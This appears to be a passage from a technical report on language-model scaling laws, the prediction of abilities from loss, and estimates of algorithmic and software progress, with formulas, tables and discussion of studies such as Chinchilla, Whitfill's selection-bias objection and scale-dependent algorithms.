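| 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.54 | 2.35 | 9.5% |
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.157 | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.046 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 0.013 | 1.83 | 16.0% |

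The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models used for the fit. The standard error of *E* is 0.03, more than twice the reducible loss in the last row, so these data don't show how much reducible loss would remain at that scale.

Training compute also doesn't determine the loss by itself. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Qwen3-8B had about 4,500. For a model of that size and number of tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.20, higher than Chinchilla's, even though Qwen3-8B used almost three times as much training compute. (This applies a formula fitted to Chinchilla's text and tokens, so it isn't an estimate of Qwen3-8B's actual loss.)

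### How reliable the formula is

The formula assumes that the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the number of tokens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that it does. The formula was accurate for balanced models but was off by several percent for small models trained on a lot of text and large ones trained on little. They raised the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power, which cut the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. In one set of experiments, the error for runs larger than any used in the fit fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but in another it hardly changed. For the largest training runs, the two formulas' estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by up to a factor of 100.

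*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of training setup and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them. This is a good reason to distrust exact exponents, but developers who keep their own setup constant can predict loss well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training started, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

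### From loss to test scores

Loss only measures how well a model predicts text, so researchers have to relate it to what the model can do. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they usually first predict loss, or a similar measure, from compute, and then predict benchmark scores from that measure.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) provides some support for the second step. Among models trained on the same mixture of text, those with the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size or design. But the relationship between loss and score varied a lot from task to task, and it held only when the training text stayed the same. Adding more code to the training text, for example, could make a model better at programming without lowering its average loss on other text.

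Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such a curve to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *s* is 1, a model scores 2% when its capability is 4 units below the difficulty, 12% when it is 2 units below, and 88% when it is 2 units above. Going from 4 units below to 2 units below adds 10 percentage points, and closing the remaining 2 units adds 38. Steady improvement can look like no progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

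### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities, including modular arithmetic, that small language models seemed to lack and large ones seemed to have, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers.

Suppose that a task takes ten steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability *p*¹⁰. Its loss per step is −ln *p*:

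| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of solving a 10-step task | Chance of solving a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

The first improvement, from 50% to 80%, removes most of the loss but leaves the model nearly useless for 10-step tasks. On 100-step tasks, almost all visible progress comes after the loss per step falls below 0.05. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

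Another possible cause is that loss ignores how a model ranks the possible tokens (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*). If a model always outputs its most likely token, a correct token with a probability of 30% never appears when a wrong one has 31%. Raising the correct token's probability to 32% makes it appear every time, though its loss falls only from 1.20 to 1.14.

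Some jumps may still be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' behaviour, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point, which is hard to explain by a pass-or-fail score. Even from a smooth curve, users couldn't have learned much in advance. Someone who needs a 100-step task done correctly gets little from a model that is right 95% of the time at each step, and a lot from one that is right 99.9% of the time.

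### How well researchers can predict abilities

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks rose predictably with training compute, and that researchers could predict it without first predicting loss. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on a wider range of tasks and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

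Better prediction methods help somewhat. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped formula. The network had to be flexible because some tasks improved steadily with scale, others levelled off, and a few got worse. This method works best for abilities that already show up in test results, and gives little warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

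In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the losses of the company's own models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could make good use of written-out reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wrote that it had not been at all clear beforehand which abilities would come with which loss. Researchers can thus predict the loss of a large training run much better than they can predict what the resulting model will do.

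### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that scaling laws show steeply diminishing returns. The fitted exponents support this for loss. If a training run costs $1 million, a run with half the reducible loss would cost $49 million to $91 million at the same prices, and one with a quarter would cost $2.4 billion to $8.3 billion. Each thousandfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the corrected formula, the first such increase from 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP lowers the loss by 1.3, and the fourth lowers it by 0.03.

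Training compute has grown quickly enough to make up for much of this. At fivefold growth a year, reducible loss would halve every 2.4 to 2.8 years with no change in method. If spending stopped growing and compute rose only with price-performance, by a factor of 1.49 a year, each halving would take 10 to 11 years.

The main reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or don't matter much. Suppose that one token in 100 depends on difficult reasoning, and that a better model gives the correct one a probability of 37% instead of 5%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, but the average falls by only 0.02. Gopher and Chinchilla show that something like this can happen:

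| Model | Loss due to limited parameters | Loss due to limited training | Total loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 67.6% |

The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 lower, yet the model made 19% fewer mistakes on the exam questions. Some of that improvement could come from its slightly different mix of training text and its better version of gradient descent.

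Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, ever smaller reductions will bring ever larger leaps in intelligence. OpenAI's figures can't establish this, because its methods changed along with its compute. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief scientist of Anthropic, made a related objection in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Kaplan compared the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

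| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss only 0.028 lower, which fits the idea that small reductions matter. But o3 improved by 22 points with almost no reduction in loss, mainly through reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, though the newsletter expresses doubt about this.

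The example of tasks with many steps gives a rough idea of how much pretraining compute could have contributed. If each step has a small chance of error, halving that chance doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If the chance of error falls as fast as reducible loss, fivefold yearly growth in compute would make the tasks a model can complete about 1.3 times as long each year. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that the length of the tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long they take people, grew more than fivefold a year. Either errors on such tasks fall much faster than average loss, or most of that growth came from something other than larger pretraining runs with the same method.

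## How fast algorithms have improved, and how uncertain the estimates are

Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. Most estimates include the effect of better training data, so Epoch AI now prefers the term *software progress*.

### Effective compute

Suppose that an old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 2 × 10²¹. The new method then has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5. If a developer uses it for a larger training run of 3 × 10²² FLOP, the model should be about as good as one trained with the old method and

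3 × 10²² × 5 = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The *effective compute of a training run* is the compute it uses multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It puts more computing power and better algorithms on the same scale, and gains from the two multiply. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

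The calculation assumes that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, which isn't true of some of the most important improvements. Effective compute is also misleading for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute. This saving of more than 30-fold was possible only because Google had already trained BERT. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't give the developer of the largest model 30 times as much effective compute.

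### Following the cheapest model

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and then look for later models that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models, on a logarithmic chart of training compute over time, gives the yearly rate of progress.

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt popular open-source image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute required fell 44-fold, from about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 1.1 × 10¹⁶. It fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving every 15 months. They found much faster progress in translation, where a Transformer from 2017 matched Seq2Seq, a network from 2014, with 61 times less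 compute, an improvement of almost 4-fold a year.

Hernandez and Brown could train the networks themselves, so they knew how much compute each had used. Retraining large language models would cost far too much, so later researchers have mostly compared models that developers had released. They often have only a handful of models at each level of performance, so one odd pair can produce an absurd estimate of the rate of improvement. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The sensible explanation for the gap is that xAI had used a lot of compute for the performance it got.

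### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once, including those that never matched one another's performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with their size, the amount of training text, the publication date and their loss on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful at a steady rate:

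*L* = *A*/(*N* × e^(*pt*))^α + *B*/(*D* × e^(*qt*))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *p* and *q* are the growth rates of the usefulness of parameters and tokens, respectively. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the rate *p* + *q* even if nobody trains a larger model. The fit separates the effects of scale and time by comparing models of different sizes and from different years.

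Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that accurately predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In this version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, had found a similar rate for image recognition. They used a similar method on more than a hundred vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every 9 months.

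If the language-model trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over those nine years. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in the models' predictions. They attributed 60 to 95% of it to larger models and more training text, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The share attributed to algorithms fell for later pairs of models, from 33% between a 2012 network and a 2018 Transformer to 7% between that Transformer and GPT-3.

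The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that large, and the researchers did not claim that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and their data don't cover training after pretraining.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. But some developers have better methods than others, and a developer's methods may affect how much compute or data it uses. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) showed that this can bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in either direction.

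If developers with the largest training runs also have the best methods, the fit attributes the gains from both to scale. It then overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates how fast algorithms have improved. These errors are reversed if developers with good methods use less data because they can compete without more. Whitfill thought both patterns were plausible.

The bias can be large because researchers calculate the rate by dividing one estimate by another. Suppose loss falls by 2% a year when the amount of training data stays the same. To find the equivalent increase in data, researchers need the exponent β, which measures how quickly loss falls as data increases. Lowering loss by 2% takes about 65% more data if β is 0.04, but less than 6% more if β is 0.37. The same yearly improvement can therefore look like rapid or very slow algorithmic progress, depending on the estimate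 of β.

These two values of β are real estimates. The 2024 study found about 0.04, while experiments that kept the algorithm the same, including the corrected Chinchilla fit, gave about 0.37. As a first pass, Whitfill concluded that the 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold. The compute needed for a given loss would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

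The error is probably smaller than ninefold. The 2024 study's preferred formula omits *E*, the loss that remains even for a perfect model, and this omission tends to lower the exponents, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. Ho and colleagues reported that including *E* made little difference to the halving time. This suggests that omitting it shrinks the estimated effects of scale and time together, so their ratio changes much less than β does. Whitfill also noted that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

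Whitfill's simulation gives a better idea of how far off such estimates could be. It used the dataset sizes and years from the 2024 study and set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but an error of a factor of two or three in the growth rate seems quite possible. Experiments would avoid this problem because the researchers would choose the method and the amount of compute.

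### Higher estimates since 2025

Newer studies mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues related the capability score they had calculated for each model to its training compute *F*:

capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure *k* without mixing the two, the researchers looked only at models from the same family, which a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in compute is then

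e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This approach answers part of Whitfill's objection, but it rests on only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When the researchers instead estimated *k* from all models with known training compute, the rate fell to 2.7. Larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods, so this version attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

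The same researchers also tracked the price of the cheapest model in each of ten narrow ranges of capability. The median decline was 10-fold a year, but the ten rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute to reach different levels of an index of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The average depends heavily on one level, where the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the same weights give about 25-fold.

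Errors in the data also push this kind of estimate up. Researchers have to estimate the training compute of many models, and choosing the model with the lowest estimate at each step tends to select those whose compute they have underestimated. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was lower than its headline figure, at 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200.

The newer estimates measure something different from the 2024 study, so they don't necessarily show that progress has sped up since then. They include some of the benefit of training after pretraining, which can raise a benchmark score without lowering the loss on ordinary text. Training on text that resembles the test questions can do the same. Models that write out long reasoning also use more inference compute, which none of these estimates include. MIRI measured how quickly developers can catch up with an ability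 that already exists. They can do this partly by distilling the model that reached it first, so catching up may be much faster than progress at the frontier.

### The price of running a model

Developers' published prices provide another check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. The number of tokens matters because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes long chains of reasoning.

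Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of this came from cheaper chips and part from competition, which lowers companies' profits. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. After dividing out hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year, which they attributed to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better data and distillation.

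That 3-fold rate is for inference, so it isn't an independent measurement of the fall in the compute needed for training, even though it is close to the 2024 study's result. Developers can also make inference cheaper by training more, for example by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Some of the fall in the price of answers that looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from extra training compute.

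The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found an even wider range in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Their estimates use prices per token, so they leave out the extra tokens that newer models use. Like Gundlach and colleagues' 5-fold to 10-fold, these estimates also include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, so they can't be compared directly with estimates for algorithms alone.

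Although the cost of achieving a given level of performance fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. On GPQA Diamond, performance at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as performance overall, so roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference. This difference was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

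### Combining the estimates

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability, counting all stages of training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He called the evidence shoddy and said his guess might change from one day to the next. Across the published estimates, the error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

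A simple comparison supports the lower part of his range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam questions. One can estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match that score from how MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models. The estimate implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or about 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years.

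Ho was also suspicious of his own figure. Efficiency gains of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. He thought better data might explain much of the gap, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate for a model of whether AI could speed up its own development, and averaged four estimates on a logarithmic scale:

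| Estimate | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, from Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Language-model training, from the 2024 study | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Image recognition, from Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5 | – |

Tadepalli's weighted average is 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Leaving out the lowest estimate would raise the average only to about 3. It is far below Ho's guess mainly because it includes neither of the studies that found the fastest progress. Tadepalli gave inference prices the most weight because his model is about the cost of running AI researchers, so 2.5 isn't the best available figure for training compute. The rate of efficiency progress caused more of the uncertainty about the model's outcome than all the other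 inputs combined.

The choice of rate makes a big difference to how much credit compute gets. If training compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is:

| Yearly factor from algorithms and data | Growth in effective compute | Share due to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times a year | 70% |
| 2.5 | 12.5 times a year | 64% |
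| 10 | 50 times a year | 41% |
| 50 | 250 times a year | 29% |

Ho's range is thus compatible with compute being the main cause of recent progress or a fairly minor one.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

A single well-documented case can be easier to check than a trend. Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 digit network, has also written nanochat, a program for training a small language model. By early 2026 it could match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy gave the cost of training both:

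GPT-2: 32 chips × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000

nanochat: 8 chips × 3 hours × about $3 an hour ≈ $73

The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests how this factor might break down:

| Cause | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
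| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| All four | 600 | 100% |

*Learning algorithms* here means the design of the network and the way training adjusts its parameters. Byrnes estimated that changes to them since 2018, apart from the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. The largest improvement, a factor of 2 or 3, came from using only some of a model's parameters for each token. Five other well-known changes together contributed a factor of less than 1.5.

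*Optimisations* make the same calculation run faster on particular hardware, for instance by moving numbers to and from memory less often. They can greatly speed up a careless first version, but the gain is limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Engineers also have to repeat much of this work for each new generation of chips.

Better data gets the largest factor because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on a much more carefully selected collection of educational text. The tasks test reasoning and knowledge, so educational text should help more with them than with predicting ordinary web pages.

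Byrnes also lists two categories that the nanochat split does not include. The first is methods that let a model work with much longer texts, which Byrnes considered important but could not quantify. The second is changes that give a model new abilities, such as handling images or reasoning at length, which are hard to express as a reduction in compute.

The split is a guess, and Byrnes did not check it in detail. He based the hardware factor on a general trend of 30% a year over seven years instead of comparing the actual chips. If hardware contributed a factor of 12, the other three causes together would have contributed a factor of 50 instead of 100. Anyone could test the rest of the split by downloading nanochat and replacing its parts one at a time, starting by training it on the kind of text used for GPT-2.

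Excluding hardware improvements, the gain is about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, just below the bottom of Ho's range. Progress of 10-fold a year would have made the training 10 million times cheaper, even on the same chips. But GPT-2 was a small model by current standards, and gains may be greater for larger ones. Much of the recent work on data and reinforcement learning is meant to produce abilities that GPT-2 never had.

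### Counting the same gain twice

Some estimates come from people inside AI companies, who know about unpublished methods. In 2025 Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. His figure included more efficient use of hardware, which his team's earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year had left out. Over seven years, that rate would give a gain of about 16,000-fold. Byrnes thought Amodei's view implied at least 3,000-fold even if progress had been slower at first, and could not see where so much could have come from. He suspected that some improvements were being counted as both algorithms and compute, but acknowledged that Amodei knows far more about training language models.

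Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company doubles the number of chips, but they spend more time waiting for one another, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes the system 1.5 times as fast, and they might reasonably record it as an algorithmic gain of 1.5. An outsider who knows only that the company has twice as many chips and still runs them at 60% would say that its compute has doubled. Multiplying the two figures gives a threefold increase, but the company can do only twice as much computation as before.

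Gains from lower numerical precision can also be counted twice. When a new chip is faster at arithmetic with fewer bits, engineers must adapt the training procedure to use the extra speed without making the model worse. They may count the resulting speedup as better software, though the chip's higher peak speed already includes it.

Estimates based on the number of operations in a training run, like the one in the 2024 study, mostly avoid this problem, because better utilisation lets a developer perform more FLOP without reducing the FLOP a model needs. The risk is greatest when someone combines a company's internal list of improvements with an outside estimate of its compute. In the example with twice as many chips, an outsider would count all of the growth as compute. Counting the engineers' work again would reduce compute's share to 63%.

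## Algorithms that pay off only with more compute

Some of the most important algorithmic methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so their value depends on how much compute a developer has. Most estimates of algorithmic progress don't reflect this, because they treat a better method as a fixed multiplier on compute.

The main study of such *scale-dependent* algorithms is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, led by Hans Gundlach. The totals given here come from its November 2026 version. Other writers still quote the higher totals from the first version, dated November 2025.

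### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers looked for inventions that could add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They undid the improvements in a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters one by one (*ablation*). Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which a modern Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

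| Improvement | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer response curve for the neurons | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Less than 1.05 times |

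They then undid four improvements at once, which gave a network much like the Transformer of 2017. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but the measured figure was only 1.33.

The researchers found the same thing when they went back further, to the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read so far, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. The researchers' explanation is that the parts of a network are adapted to one another, much as an old engine might run worse in a modern car than in the car it was built for. Swapping one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it was.

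These factors come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs gave 5.9 for the whole change from the LSTM and 2.7 for the four later improvements, so the numbers are approximate. But the total is small by either method. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test, it stays below 100, far below 22,000.

### Two lines that move apart

The researchers next trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes each, from 1.6 million parameters to 11 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both. At a loss of 5.3 the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a lower loss it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain from switching to Transformers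 at a factor of 60, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimated it at 20 to 50 for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, each design's reducible loss falls along a straight line as training compute grows. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss is the compute-equivalent gain. The Transformer's line is steeper, so this gain grows as the loss falls.

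The same can be written as a formula. If the reducible loss is *a* × *C*^−*p* for the LSTM and *b* × *C*^−*q* for the Transformer, setting the two equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with *C*. Dividing that by *C* gives

gain = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

With equal exponents, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If *q* is 1.3 times *p*, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, which is roughly what the experiments suggest. Starting from a gain of 8 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, this rule gives:

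| Training compute of the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM | Compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8 | 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 32 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 128 | 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 512 | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2,048 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

If the largest runs grow 4.2-fold a year, moving down one row takes a little over three years. The gain then rises by 54% a year, even with no new inventions after the Transformer. Someone who compares each year's models with an LSTM would see steady algorithmic progress, but would see none if they used the previous year's Transformer instead. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison.

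The other large scale-dependent gain came from adopting the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data, in place of Kaplan and colleagues' recipe. The two recipes give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP. With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 makes the model about five times too large and leaves it with a fifth of the tokens it should have. The older recipe therefore becomes less efficient with scale, though the researchers calculated that the inefficiency stays below a factor of 10 up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

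*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.6. The paper's first version gave 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025.

### If compute had stopped growing

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much algorithmic progress there would have been if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held fixed, doubling about every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of the actual gain.

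Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for most of the remaining 155-fold gain. Without that step, efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP would hardly have improved in eight years. The current version's smaller gains would probably make both rates slower. The result also depends on the level at which compute is fixed, because the Transformer would have brought a smaller gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a larger one at 10²¹ FLOP.

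The lost half of the gain needs both the newer algorithm and more compute, because an LSTM would not have produced it with any realistic amount of compute. Crediting it entirely to compute would therefore be a mistake, and the share credited to each cause depends on which is added first.

However, the result implies that if growth in training compute slows around 2029, as some projections suggest, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make different methods worthwhile, and that nobody knows how many useful ones exist at levels no developer has reached. Past progress at small scales is then a poor guide to future progress at large ones, which could be faster or slower.

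### Weak points in the evidence

All the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the largest 2023 training runs in the calculation used about 10²². The models were so small because Gundlach had little compute for the project. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called extrapolating this far heroic, since the trends might change at scales that nobody tested. The study's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The highest total would more than account for Ho's earlier estimate, while the lowest would leave most of it unexplained.

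The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the Transformers, since developers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and there is very little research on scaling LSTMs. When the researchers turned off dropout, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. With better settings at every size, the LSTM's line might be steeper. But the Transformer's measured exponent, 0.094, is close to what Porian and colleagues found when splitting text into tokens the same way, so at least that half of the comparison seems sound.

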